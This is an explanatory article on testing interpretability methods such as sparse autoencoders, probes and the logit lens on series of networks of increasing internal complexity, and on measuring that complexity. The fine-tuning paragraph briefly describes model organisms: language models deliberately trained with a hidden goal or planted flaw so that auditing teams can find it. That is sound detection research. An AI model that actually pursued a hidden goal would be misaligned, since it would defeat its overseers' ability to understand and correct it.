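# Synthetic evolution studies: testing interpretability methods on networks of growing internal complexity

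## What the studies ask and the terms they use

Interpretability is the part of AI research that tries to explain a neural network by examining the numbers it computes between input and output and the connections that produce them. Researchers develop most interpretability methods on networks where they can partly check the results. If a method labels part of an image classifier a curve detector, anyone can feed in pictures of curves and see whether that part responds. The systems people most want to understand are larger, and their internal concepts may be richer than ours. For some of those concepts, nobody would know the right answer to check a method's results against.

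In a synthetic evolution study, the experimenter decides what a network will contain, builds it that way, and checks whether an interpretability method finds those contents. The experimenter then repeats the test on versions that each contain a little more, until the method fails. Each such network, dataset, or set of artificial internal signals is called a testbed, and the ordered set of testbeds is called a series.

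"Synthetic evolution studies" is not a standard name, and most of the relevant work goes under other names, such as synthetic data models, benchmarks with known answers, model organisms or evolved agents. "Evolution" here means any growth in complexity, whether through ordinary training, a setting that the experimenter turns up, or mutation and selection. Some interpretability researchers also draw the comparison with biology. Naomi Saphra of Harvard, interviewed in Quanta Magazine's *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves*, argued that trained networks may carry vestigial parts. For instance, image classifiers develop neurons that respond strongly to a single class such as cats, yet the classifiers perform better if training prevents those neurons from forming.

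### Why richer concepts might defeat the methods

Chris Olah, one of the founders of the field, draws a curve of how readable networks are as they grow stronger. Evan Hubinger (2019) described it in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* after long exchanges with Olah, but warned that the account was his own reading. Very simple models, such as linear regression, are easy to interpret. Somewhat larger ones are messy, and Olah's theory is that they lack the capacity to form the concepts they need, so they use confused ones. Stronger models become easier to read again, as the image classifier InceptionV1 is compared with the weaker AlexNet. On this account, readability falls again around human level, because the concepts stay well defined but become alien to humans.

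*Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?*, an essay on the University of Chicago's existential-risk site, considers which human concepts an AGI would replace first. It suggests that everyday perceptual concepts would probably survive, since there may be no better way to tell dogs from other things than by the features people already use. Theoretical concepts are less secure, since humans themselves keep replacing them. Physics has changed a great deal since the ancient Greeks, while the concept of a dog has hardly changed. People also invent concepts for a purpose, such as the pawn in chess, which nobody would arrive at without the game. A system working in domains that humans have never conceptualised could invent many concepts of this kind. If this is right, an interpretability method that works on dogs and curves has succeeded on the kind of concept where it was least likely to fail.

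In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) define a concept as a reusable unit of information that need not have a natural human description. They note that researchers have barely explored concepts without one. The benchmarks they think the field still needs include synthetic tasks with known circuits and toy models with known mechanisms. A synthetic series cannot include a truly alien concept, because the experimenter has to understand whatever goes into it. But it can include increasing amounts of structure, packed more and more tightly, which is at least part of what would make an advanced system hard to interpret.

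### The parts of a study

Every study of this type tests a method on networks in which the experimenter increases one property, the complexity variable, from step to step. Each study has a ground truth, which is what the experimenter put in the networks or proved to be there. It also needs a baseline, usually the score an investigator can reach from inputs and outputs alone, and a criterion of failure for deciding when the method has stopped working.

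In *Pando* (2026), for example, the testbeds are language models with a hidden decision tree, a nested set of if-then questions about the fields of an input. The complexity variable is the depth of the tree. Several of the methods under test measure how the output responds to small changes inside the model, while the baseline investigator has only sample inputs and outputs. At depth 1, most investigators exceeded 95% accuracy. At depth 2, the gradient method RelP led the baseline by 6.5 percentage points, and by depth 4 every method scored between 57% and 61%.

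The methods had stopped helping by that criterion. But *Pando* also scored how well investigators identified the fields that the rule depends on, and the advantage of gradient methods on this score grew with depth, from 6.1 points to 22.7. These methods still helped investigators find the right fields when they could no longer recover the exact thresholds.

The complexity variable can also be misleading. In *How to train your model organism* (2026), a rule using a single field matched ten of the twenty depth-2 rules on every sampled case.

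### Activations, features and superposition

When a network processes an input, each of its units computes a number, called its activation. If a layer has two units with activations of 0.2 and 0.9, the two numbers can be drawn as an arrow on a sheet of paper. A layer with a thousand units gives an arrow in a thousand dimensions. A representation is the pattern of activations a network uses to encode something.

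A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, and researchers often model it as a direction. The classic example comes from word embeddings, the lists of numbers that stand for words inside a language model. Subtracting the numbers for "man" from those for "king" and adding those for "woman" gives a result near "queen", as if gender had a direction of its own. The definition of a feature is not settled. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three definitions and leaned towards calling a feature any property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron, though they admitted that this was slightly circular.

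That work, from Anthropic and Harvard, is the usual starting point for the modern studies, although researchers in artificial life had long been evolving small simulated agents and analysing the results. It examined why many single neurons in real networks respond to several unrelated things. The suspected cause was superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions, so the features' directions have to overlap.

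The toy model is small enough to write down. The input *x* is a list of *n* feature values. A matrix *W* squeezes it into *m* dimensions, with *m* smaller than *n*, and the same matrix turned on its side tries to recover it:

*h* = *Wx*,  *y* = ReLU(*W*ᵀ*h* + *b*)

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and *b* is a list of adjustable offsets. Training adjusts the network to bring *y* closer to *x*. Each column of *W* is the direction of one feature, so an observer can see exactly what the network stores and where.

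Elhage and colleagues gave such a network two dimensions in which to represent five features of unequal importance. When the features were active most of the time, the network represented the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, as two pairs, each made of features pointing in opposite directions. When each was absent 90% of the time, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon.

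Sparsity matters because features that are present together can interfere with each other. Suppose the five arrows have length 1 and only feature 1 is present. Projecting the activation onto each direction gives 1 for feature 1, about 0.31 for each of its neighbours and −0.81 for the two on the far side. ReLU removes the negative values and an offset of −0.31 removes the small positive ones, so only feature 1 remains. If features 1 and 3 are present together, the value for each is 0.19, while the value for feature 2, which lies between them and is absent, is 0.62. After the offset and ReLU, only feature 2 remains. The output therefore misses both features that are present and includes one that is absent, which is tolerable only if such coincidences are rare.

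The same team found that features switch into superposition abruptly, in what physicists call a phase change, and that a network can carry out simple computations, such as taking absolute values, on features stored this way. They were cautious about real networks, writing that "it's very unclear what to generalize". *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026), which makes all features equally important, states that up to *m* stored features can be at right angles to each other, and any more must overlap. The number of features per dimension is therefore a natural complexity variable.

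### The methods under test

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns to express activations as a sum of a few directions from a long list. It approximates the activation *h* by *Dz*, where the columns of *D* are the learned directions and the entries of *z* are their coefficients. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the size of *z* that keeps most of its entries at zero. A perfect SAE would find five directions in the pentagon's two-dimensional activations, but nobody knows how many it should find in a commercial language model. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) therefore returned to the toy model to validate a way of measuring how much superposition a network contains using SAEs.

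Training a linear probe requires labels. To look for tense, a researcher might record the activations for a thousand sentences, mark each sentence as past or present, and fit a linear classifier. High accuracy means that the activations contain information about tense, but not that the network uses it, as Barez and colleagues stress. A sensible control is to repeat the procedure with random labels and check how accurate the probe still is.

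A language model's last step converts activations into a score for every possible next word. The logit lens applies this step to activations from earlier layers. If the model is given the sequence A B C A B, the lens might show C entering the top twenty candidates halfway through the layers, well before C ranks first at the last layer. Its weakness is that the middle layers may store information in a format that the last step can't convert correctly.

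Gradient attribution scores each part of the input by how strongly the output responds to a small change in it. For a network that approves loans, a high score on the applicant's postcode would be a warning, but it wouldn't show how the network processes the postcode.

A circuit is the subset of a network's components and connections that carries out a given computation. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2025), describes a circuit that answers a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas. The feature for Dallas triggers one for Texas, which combines with "capital" to produce Austin.

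Fine-tuning is further training of a finished network on a smaller, chosen set of examples, as when a company trains a general language model on its own support conversations. It is the usual way to make a model organism, which is a model with a known behaviour deliberately trained into it so that others can test methods for finding it. In 2019 Olah's team at OpenAI ran an early version of such a test, which Hubinger calls the auditing game. One researcher altered an image classifier, perhaps so that it labelled any picture with both a dog and a cat as a rifle, and a colleague had to diagnose the change without looking at the errors. Barez and colleagues describe a later case in which researchers fine-tuned a language model to have a hidden goal and asked several teams to find it. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) tested four techniques, including the logit lens, on 61 organisms and found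 that their performance was generally limited and depended on extras such as access to a reference model for comparison.

### The dispute over scaling

Researchers disagree about whether interpretability methods can keep up with more complex systems. Testing the methods on a series of networks of growing internal complexity is one of the few experiments that could provide direct evidence.

AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that reverse-engineering a modern model into parts and circuits, known as mechanistic interpretability, cannot produce an explanation short enough for a person to keep in mind. The model's weights fill terabytes, and if a paragraph could capture its behaviour, the model would not have needed to be so large. The essay adds that a compressed explanation leaves out rare cases, where much of the danger lies. It recommends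 studying patterns across many neurons from the top down, much as meteorologists study weather without following molecules.

The essay supports this with several disappointing results. Some saliency maps, a form of gradient attribution, barely changed when researchers set layers of the network to random values. A months-long study of the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla found components that seemed to perform a task but performed worse when the task's format changed slightly. Google DeepMind cut back its work on SAEs after they did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent.

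The compression argument counts against anyone who hopes for a short explanation, but Olah never promised one. According to Hubinger, Olah compares the goal to turning a compiled program back into source code, which people could read even if it were as long as the Linux kernel. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how long an explanation can be and still be useful. The recorded failures also differ in kind, since a saliency map that ignores the network's weights is broken at any network size, whereas the Chinchilla result may be due to scale. A list of cases from different models is not enough to separate the two kinds of failure.

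Amodei, the most prominent optimist, bets strongly in an essay that within five to ten years interpretability will be a reliable "MRI for AI", able to diagnose problems even in very advanced systems. Part of the evidence is that Anthropic used SAEs to find more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model. Amodei also thinks that even a small model may hold a billion concepts or more, in which case Anthropic found about 3% of them. The count also doesn't show that the features are the right ones, since there was no list of correct features to check them against. Anthropic has run an exercise with a known answer, in which one team planted a flaw in a model and other teams searched for it. Several found it, some with the help of interpretability tools.

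Direct comparisons of real models do not clearly support either the idea that stronger models have clearer concepts or the idea that capability itself makes models opaque. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) used SAEs to extract features from six vision models and asked people to predict where in a new image each feature would respond. A conventional model, trained on labelled images, scored 86 on a scale where chance is 50, while four general-purpose models of about the same size scored between 71 and 80. Yet across the six, readability did not track performance on any benchmark the team examined. Six models are a small sample, though, and they differ in both training data and objective, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of either. A series of networks that differ in a single complexity variable should avoid this problem.

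Some researchers have set the question aside. Neel Nanda, in the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, described moving a team from seeking complete understanding to working on proxy tasks that it can test on today's models. Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, propose judging interpretability by the decisions it makes possible. They value simplified set-ups as controlled testbeds, but warn that insights from them may not transfer to realistic settings.

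## Planning the study and checking that complexity grew

To plan a series, researchers decide what to vary, what to hold fixed, how to check that complexity rose inside the networks, and what result will count as the method's failure. These decisions are easiest to make in that order, and each guards against a decline in the scores that has nothing to do with the method.

### What to vary

The complexity variable should be the property that the experimenter suspects will make the method fail. The usual candidates affect different parts of a network.

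| Complexity variable | What it changes inside the network | What it leaves alone |
|---|---|---|
| Features per dimension | How many directions share the same space | How the features relate to each other |
| Correlation between features | How often features occur together, and so how easily a method mistakes two for one | The number of features |
| Depth of a feature hierarchy | How many features depend on a parent, as "poodle" depends on "dog" | The number of features, if the experimenter fixes it |
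| Depth of a rule | How many tests the network has to chain together | The inputs and their statistics |
| Parameter count | The room for storing and computing things | The task and the data |
| Training time | Whatever the network has learned so far | The task, the data source and the architecture |
| Selection pressure | Which mutated networks survive to have offspring | The set of possible mutations |

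The task design sets the number, correlation and hierarchy of features and the depth of a rule, so the experimenter knows their values. Parameter count, training time and selection pressure affect the network's complexity indirectly. Doubling a network's width makes room for more structure, but the network may not use it, and evolved networks can gain nodes without behaving differently. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (Greenspan, Berman and colleagues, 2026) treats width, learning rate and dataset size as control parameters that push a network into one broad way of learning or another. A series of networks of increasing width may therefore jump between two kinds of solution instead of gradually becoming more complex.

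Even a single property of the task is hard to change without changing another. Suppose a layer has 100 dimensions and stores 100 features, each present in 5% of inputs, so that five are present at a time on average. If the number of features rises to 400 and each is still present in 5% of inputs, the average rises to 20. If the features' directions are random, any two overlap by about 0.1 in a space of this size. The interference that an absent feature picks up then grows from about 0.22 to about 0.45, compared with a signal of 1 for a feature that is present. Both the number of features and the number present at once have increased, and either change could make an interpretability method perform worse.

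The experimenter could keep five features active at a time by making each one rarer, present in 1.25% of inputs. But then each feature appears in a quarter as many examples, and a method may miss it for lack of data. Using four times as much data would restore the number of examples, but the dataset would then grow along the series. Some other quantity always changes with the feature count. The experimenter should state in the plan which one it is, and a short side series that varies only that quantity will show how much it matters.

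### Imposed and emergent complexity

Imposed complexity is the structure the experimenter writes into the data, the rule or the activations, while emergent complexity is the structure a network develops in training. Experiments with cellular automata show that the two can differ widely.

An elementary cellular automaton is a row of black and white cells in which each cell's next colour depends only on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. Each of the 256 possible rules can be written as a table of eight entries. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) trained language models to predict the state of a 64-cell row after 48 steps. Under rule 15, which produces repeating patterns, the loss fell quickly and levelled off, because there was little to learn. Under rule 30, which produces apparent chaos, the loss did not fall. Under rule 54, which mixes order and disorder,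 the loss kept falling as training went on. The three rules are equally long, so an experimenter who measured complexity by rule length would have recorded no difference between them.

A network can also learn more than the process that generated its data contains. Finzi and colleagues illustrate this with a murder mystery. The writer can choose the murderer first and write the clues to fit, but a reader trying to predict the murderer has to work from the clues. One of their experiments used random sequences of eight symbols, in which each symbol's probabilities depended only on the symbol before it. The program generating the data looked up every probability in a full table, but the model saw only part of that table. The model learned to look up the visible part and to estimate the hidden part from the sequence so far, which the generating program never did.

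More computing power can reverse the effect. On rule 54, models that predicted the final state directly learned more structure as their computing budget grew. Beyond a certain budget, a model that worked through the intermediate states did better. The measured structure then dropped abruptly, probably because this model had learned the short rule itself.

A trained network can learn structure that was not in its design, so a method that reports such structure may be right. It is therefore safer to score a method on how much of the planted structure it recovers, and to record any other structure separately until someone has tested whether the network uses it. Artificial activations avoid this problem because they are generated directly from the design, without training.

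The analysis can also make complexity appear to grow. Greenspan and colleagues note that enlarging an SAE often splits a coarse feature, such as one for scientists, into separate features for Einstein, Turing and Goeppert-Mayer, even though the network hasn't changed. If a study uses larger SAEs for larger networks, the change in SAE size causes part of any rise in the feature count. Running the same few SAE sizes at every step avoids this.

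### What to hold fixed

The experimenter first needs to control for task performance, because harder tasks take longer to learn. If every network trains for the same time, those with the hardest tasks may reach only 70% accuracy. If a method fails to find the planted rule in these networks, its result may be correct, because they have not fully learned the rule. Training every network to the same accuracy solves this, provided the experimenter also reports how many networks never reached it. But networks with harder tasks then train for longer, which itself changes their representations. Since the experimenter cannot equalise both accuracy and training time, a reasonable compromise is to run the series twice, once with each held equal, and to trust only a decline in the method's success that appears in both runs.

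The amount of data can create a false trend in either direction. A fixed amount gives the method fewer examples of each feature as features get rarer, while a growing amount gives the later networks an advantage. A fixed amount can also limit how complex the networks become. *Representations Have Trajectories* (2026) describes a series of networks that receive lists of 64 random numbers and learn to compute a linear function of them. Complexity is set by the function's rank, which is the number of independent input directions that affect the output. The rank takes the values 1, 4, 16, 24, 32 and 64, while the input size, output size and number of training examples stay fixed.

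However, the 32 training examples can span at most 32 directions, so the training answers have a rank of at most 32 whether the function behind them has rank 32 or 64. In this respect, the last two steps of the series give the networks equally complex data. It is better to work out how many examples the hardest step needs and use that number at every step.

Architecture matters because it can move a complexity measure in an unexpected direction. *Pointwise Generalization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) tracked effective rank, roughly the number of directions that a network's activations use, in networks learning to classify handwritten digits and small photographs. Effective rank fell during training, and it fell further in networks with more parameters. A series that used parameter count as a stand-in for internal complexity would have gone from more complex to less complex by this measure.

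The models in a series also need to start from the same kind of weights. *LLM Pretraining Shapes a Generalizable Manifold* (2026) compared models trained on time series from random weights with models first trained on language. Effective rank fell in all 28 layers together in the random-start models. In the language-trained models, it fell in the early and late layers but rose in the middle ones. Mixing the two kinds of model in one series would make their representations differ even if the task stayed the same.

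### Four measures of internal complexity

**Effective rank.** The experimenter records a layer's activations on many inputs and finds the variance along each principal direction, *λ*₁, *λ*₂ and so on. Dividing each by their total gives the shares *pᵢ*, and then

effective rank = exp(−Σ *pᵢ* ln *pᵢ*)

The result ranges from 1, when all the variation lies along one direction, to the number of dimensions, when the variation spreads evenly over all of them. If two directions account for 0.9 and 0.1 of the variation, the result is 1.38.

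Papers compute this measure in different ways. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (Li, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) uses the variances. *IdEst* (Mordacq, Kalogeiton and Oudot, 2026) uses the singular values, which for centred activations are proportional to the square roots of the variances. With singular values, the same two directions give 1.75. Both papers call the measure RankMe, so a study should state its formula. The number of inputs also matters, since 50 activations can span at most 50 directions. *NeuroLens* (2026), which applies the measure to brain recordings, takes the same number of trials from each day before comparing days.

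Effective rank cannot exceed the number of dimensions, so it cannot detect superposition. Five equally frequent features arranged as a regular pentagon in two dimensions give an effective rank of 2, the same as two features at right angles. Correlation between features lowers effective rank, even though it makes the features harder to tell apart. Two equally variable features at right angles give 2 when they are independent and 1.38 when their correlation is 0.8.

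The measure also gives little weight to low-variance directions, which can matter a great deal. When Li and colleagues removed the ten highest-variance directions from the representations of OLMo-2-7B, an open language model, its accuracy on a set of science questions went from 97.0% to 96.6%. When they kept only those ten, accuracy fell to 15.5%.

**Intrinsic dimension.** This is the number of coordinates needed to locate a point on the curve or surface where the activations lie. A point on a helix has three coordinates in space, but anyone who already knows the helix needs only the distance along it. One common estimator uses the distances from an activation *x* to its *k* nearest neighbours:

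*d*(*x*) = [ (1/(*k*−1)) Σ ln(*Tₖ*(*x*)/*Tᵢ*(*x*)) ]⁻¹

Here *Tᵢ*(*x*) is the distance to the *i*-th nearest neighbour, and the sum runs from *i* = 1 to *k*−1. In high dimensions a point's neighbours tend to be almost equally far away, so the logarithms are small and the estimate is large.

Mordacq and colleagues prefer to estimate dimension from the minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that joins all the points. For *n* points in *d* dimensions, the tree's length grows in proportion to *n* raised to the power (*d*−1)/*d*. Quadrupling the number of points on a flat sheet doubles the tree's length, while adding points on a curve barely changes it. With up to 200 points evenly spaced along a helix, this estimator converged on the correct dimension of 1. Two estimators based on neighbours did not, and one of them diverged.

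In *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, Schulte and Rügamer (2026) raise a more general objection to the estimates based on neighbours. Almost every layer in common use can stretch distances only by a bounded factor, and they prove that such a layer cannot raise the intrinsic dimension of the data passing through it. Yet almost all published studies report estimates that rise through the early layers, so the estimates do not track the true dimension, or even show which layers have a higher one. Schulte and Rügamer found that the estimates instead follow how variance is spread across directions, which is close to what effective rank measures. For language models, the true dimension is zero because separate sequences of words map to separate points.

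Intrinsic dimension also doesn't measure the number of stored features. If exactly three features of varying strength are active in every input, the activations lie on three-dimensional pieces whether a large layer stores 50 features or 500. In a synthetic study, though, the experimenter knows how many independent quantities generated the inputs, and can test an estimator against that number before relying on it.

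**The local learning coefficient.** This measure concerns a network's weights rather than its activations. Let *V*(*ε*) be the volume of weight settings near the trained ones whose loss is within *ε* of the minimum. As *ε* shrinks,

*V*(*ε*) ≈ *cε*^*λ*

apart from a possible logarithmic factor, and the exponent *λ* is the local learning coefficient. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, give two examples with only two weights. For the loss *w*₁² + *w*₂², the coefficient is 1, so making the tolerance 16 times tighter leaves a sixteenth of the volume. For *w*₁²*w*₂⁴ it is 1/4, and the same change leaves half the volume. The second solution is simpler in the sense that its weights need less exact values.

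In practice, researchers estimate the coefficient by letting the weights wander near their trained values *w*\* and recording how much the loss rises on average:

*λ* ≈ (*n*/ln *n*) × (average loss nearby − loss at *w*\*)

where *n* is the number of training examples. Furman and Lau (2024), in *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale*, checked such estimates on networks with up to 100 million parameters and no nonlinear steps, for which theory supplies the true value, and found them accurate. For ordinary networks the evidence is indirect. Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, proved that the coefficient sets the leading cost of describing a model as part of a code for its data. They then found that models in the Pythia family, with up to 6.9 billion parameters, were harder to compress when their estimated coefficients were larger.

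Networks in a series can perform equally well but differ in complexity, and the coefficient can detect the difference. Lau and colleagues trained an image classifier with various settings and found that higher learning rates and smaller batches gave lower coefficients, even though most of the training losses fell to zero.

But the coefficient is a single number for all the weights, so it doesn't show whether the added complexity is in the layer under study. It also requires a trained network near a minimum of its loss, so it can't be used on artificial activations. The sampling can take many passes through the data. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) offers a related measure of volume that needs only a few samples and also works far from a minimum.

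**Epiplexity.** In January 2026, Finzi and colleagues proposed a description-length measure that separates structure from randomness. Among all programs *P* that run within a time limit *T*, let *P*\* be the one that minimises

|*P*| + E[log₂ 1/*P*(*X*)]

The first term is the length of the program in bits. The second is the expected number of further bits needed to encode the data *X* using the program. Epiplexity is the length of *P*\* alone. A long string of random digits has almost no epiplexity, because a very short program describes it as well as any program can, and all the remaining bits are randomness.

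Nobody can search through all programs, so the measure relies on neural networks. The quick estimate is the area between a network's loss curve and its final loss. If the loss falls in a straight line from 5 bits per word to 3 over the first million words and then stays flat, the area is half of 2 × 1,000,000, or a million bits. A more rigorous estimate, which trains one model on another's output, usually takes 2 to 10 times as long. The quick estimate is typically several times larger, but the two correlate well across the datasets that Finzi and colleagues tried. *Compositional Objectives* (2026) points out that neither provides a low-compute measurement for each batch of data, so epiplexity is better suited to checking a network after training than to steering it as it learns.

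Epiplexity usually grows with both data and compute, so the amounts of both need to stay the same at every step of a series. It measures how much structure a learner can extract, regardless of how the network arranges that structure. A network that gives every feature its own dimension could have the same epiplexity as one that stores features in superposition, though only the second would be difficult for an SAE to handle.

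### When the measures disagree

Mordacq and colleagues tracked an image network as it trained with DINO, a technique that needs no labels. Intrinsic dimension fell while effective rank rose, and classifiers fitted to the representations grew more accurate. Both changes can happen together because a curve, such as a helix, that winds through more directions of space has a higher effective rank, but one number still locates any point on it. Whether this network became more complex therefore depends on the measure. The rise in effective rank is probably more relevant to a study of linear probes or SAEs, which work with straight directions.

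This result seems to conflict with that of Schulte and Rügamer, who found that estimates of intrinsic dimension rose and fell with the spread of variance. But they compared the layers of finished networks using neighbour-based estimators, whereas the DINO result compares stages of training using spanning trees. The relation between the two measures evidently varies, so a study cannot substitute one for the other.

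Effective rank is also hard to compare between architectures. It cannot exceed the number of dimensions, so if two networks both use all their dimensions equally, the wider one scores higher. Among the trained image models that Mordacq and colleagues studied, the largest, with 7 billion parameters, was a clear outlier compared with a smaller model of the same family, although the two had similar accuracy.

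Training time is also a risky way to vary complexity, because effective rank can fall as well as rise during training. Li and colleagues measured it throughout the training of two families of language models. The loss fell almost steadily, but effective rank collapsed at the start, then expanded two- or threefold, and then contracted. An experimenter who picked three checkpoints could find a rise, a fall or no change, depending on which ones they picked. Final performance is a poor substitute for measuring effective rank. *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models* (2026) examined the effective rank of the matrix that turns activations into word scores. Higher rank generally went with lower loss, but many models with high rank performed badly.

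The experimenter should therefore name one main measure in the plan, chosen to suit the variable and the method, and report the others beside it. None of the four is ideal when the variable is the number of features per dimension. It is more direct to train a linear probe for each planted feature and count how many features the probes can read. The check should not use the method under test. In a series that tests SAEs, for example, an SAE that missed most features would make the network look simple. If the chosen measure does not rise between two steps, the experimenter should treat them as one step.

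### The failure criterion

A raw score is hard to compare across steps, because the task becomes harder for everyone. A better quantity is the share of the gap closed:

share closed = (method − baseline) / (ceiling − baseline)

The baseline is again the score from inputs and outputs alone, and the ceiling is the best available score, either from a probe trained with the correct labels or from the known answer. A method gets 0 if it matches the baseline and 1 if it matches the ceiling.

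In an invented example, the baseline scores 60 at the first step, the method 84 and the ceiling 90, so the share of the gap closed is 24/30, or 0.80. At the fourth step the scores are 52, 60 and 84, and the share is 8/32, or 0.25. The method's raw score fell by 24 points, but the baseline also fell by 8 and the ceiling by 6, so part of the drop came from the harder task. The gap between baseline and ceiling hardly changed, while the method's lead over the baseline shrank by two thirds.

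The shares depend on the choice of ceiling. In this example, they become 0.60 and 0.17 if the known answer, at 100 points, replaces the probe. A share measured against the probe shows how much of the linearly readable information the method finds without labels. Using the known answer also penalizes the method for information that the network never stored in readable form. Either ceiling is defensible if the experimenter chooses it before seeing the results.

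A method may also score above a supposed ceiling. Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, tested explanations of prediction models by adding up the effects each explanation assigned to the input variables and checking how well the total reproduced the model's predictions. As a reference, they used the sum of partial dependence curves, each of which plots the model's average prediction against one variable. They proved that this is the best possible sum when the variables are independent. On real data, where variables depend on one another, 48% of the results from other explanation methods exceeded it. If a method's share is well above 1 in a synthetic study, researchers should likewise check the ceiling before crediting the method.

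The scoring itself needs a trial run. Selbæk and Hammer damaged explanations by known amounts and checked whether standard quality metrics gave them worse scores. The infidelity metric failed to detect a shuffled explanation, and metrics that reward simple or sparse explanations scored the damaged version above the intact one. Their own processing smooths some explanations into curves, so they also tested that smoothing on the model's predictions, with no explanation involved. It did worse than every explanation method, so it could not account for the methods' scores. The equivalent control in a series of networks is to give the baseline the same processing as the method. If a language model turns the method's output into a guess about the hidden rule, the same language model should make the baseline's guess from inputs and outputs.

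The plan can then state the criterion in one sentence, for instance that the method fails at the first step where its share closed is reliably below 0.3 and stays there at the next step. The plan should also state which score enters the formula. *Pando*'s two scores pointed in opposite directions, so an experimenter who chose between them afterwards could have reported either success or failure. The report should also include the raw scores, since the share can fall because the baseline improved, even if the method got no worse. If the baseline in the example rose from 60 to 80 while the method stayed at 84 and the ceiling at 90, the share would halve to 0.40.

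### Room for a trend, and how many networks to train

Scores cannot show a trend when the task is so easy that even a weakened method gets nearly everything right, or when they are already near chance and cannot fall much further. In *Pando*, the shallowest rules have the first problem and the deepest have the second, so almost all the information about when the methods stop helping must come from the depths in between.

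The share of the gap between baseline and ceiling that a method closes is unreliable when the gap is small, because dividing by a small number magnifies noise. With 400 yes-or-no test questions, a score near 60% has a standard error of about 2.4 points. That becomes an error of 0.08 in the share if the gap is 32 points, but 0.6 if the gap is 4 points, which makes the share meaningless. If the ceiling falls to the baseline, even a probe trained with the right answers cannot read the feature, so the step cannot be used to judge the method. A plan can exclude such steps in advance by setting a minimum gap, such as 10 points.

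A pilot with one or two networks per step is usually enough to find the useful range. The series can then begin where the method scores clearly below the ceiling and end where the ceiling is still clearly above the baseline. Most of the steps can go near the point where the method is expected to fail. A finer score, such as one that gives partial credit for finding some of the fields in a rule, also helps.

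The pilot cannot show how much networks at the same step differ from one another, and that determines how many each step needs. A standard approximation for comparing two steps is

*k* ≈ 16*s*²/*δ*²

where *k* is the number of networks per step, *s* is the standard deviation of the share closed among networks at the same step, and *δ* is the smallest drop worth detecting. This gives about an 80% chance of detecting a real drop of that size at the usual 5% significance level. If *s* is 0.15, detecting a drop of 0.30 takes four networks per step, and detecting a drop of 0.15 takes 16. When the answer is as low as four, one or two more are advisable, because so few networks give a poor estimate of *s*.

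The networks at each step should be trained separately and have separate ground truths, such as different random rules of the same depth. Retraining on one rule with new random seeds shows only how much training varies, and that rule may be unusually easy. Suppose the standard deviation is 0.10 between rules and another 0.10 between seeds, and 12 networks can be trained per step. Twelve rules with one seed each give the step's average a standard error of 0.04, while three rules with four seeds each give 0.06. A second seed for a few of the rules is still useful because it separates the two sources of variation.

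The method may need several seeds of its own. Two SAEs trained on the same activations with different seeds can return different features, an instability that Barez and colleagues list among the known failure modes of SAEs. Training three SAEs per network and averaging their results before comparing steps would reduce this noise. The three SAEs still count as one network in the formula for *k*, because they share that network's peculiarities.

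## Synthetic activations with known features

The most tightly controlled testbed contains no trained network. The experimenter writes a list of features, gives each one a direction, and generates activations by adding the directions of whichever features are present. The experimenter then trains an SAE on these activations without giving it the list, and compares the directions it learned with the true ones.

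The test takes little compute. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) describes a generator that produces 300,000 activations a second on one GPU, and an SAE trains on them in 15 to 20 minutes. An experimenter can therefore change one property of the features at a time and train new SAEs after each change.

### The parts of a sparse autoencoder

An SAE encodes an activation *h* as a list of coefficients *z*, then decodes the list into an approximation *ĥ*:

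*z* = *σ*(*E*(*h* − *b*) + *e*)

*ĥ* = *Dz* + *b*

Each row of *E* is a detector for one of the learned directions in *D*. The offsets *b* and *e* are adjustable, and *σ* is a function that sets most coefficients to zero. Each position in *z* is a latent, which fires when its coefficient is above zero. Training minimises

‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² + *λS*(*z*) + *αA*

Besides the reconstruction error and the sparsity penalty *S*, some versions include a term *A* to revive dead latents (those that never fire). The constants *λ* and *α* set the weights of *S* and *A*. L0 is the average number of latents that fire on an input.

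SAE versions differ mainly in how they keep *z* sparse.

| Version | How it limits the number of active latents |
|---|---|
| Standard L1 | *S* is the sum of the coefficients, so every active latent adds to the penalty |
| JumpReLU | Each latent has a learned threshold and outputs zero below it |
| TopK | Only the *k* largest coefficients survive on each input |
| BatchTopK | Only the largest coefficients in a batch survive, *k* per input on average |
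| Matryoshka | As BatchTopK, but the first 128, 512 and 2,048 latents must each reconstruct the activation on their own as well |
| Matching pursuit | The SAE picks *k* latents one after another |

Matching pursuit, which has no encoder matrix, finds the latent whose direction best matches the activation, subtracts that latent's contribution, and repeats the search on what is left.

### How SynthSAEBench generates an activation

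For each feature, the generator draws a random number from a bell curve, and the feature fires if the number exceeds a threshold. A feature that should fire on 5% of inputs has a threshold 1.645 standard deviations above the average. Each number combines 25 random quantities shared by all features with one unique to that feature, so that features using the shared quantities in similar proportions tend to fire together.

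Each firing feature gets a strength *cᵢ*, drawn from another bell curve with negative values set to zero. The average strength falls from 5 for the most frequent features to 4 for the rarest.

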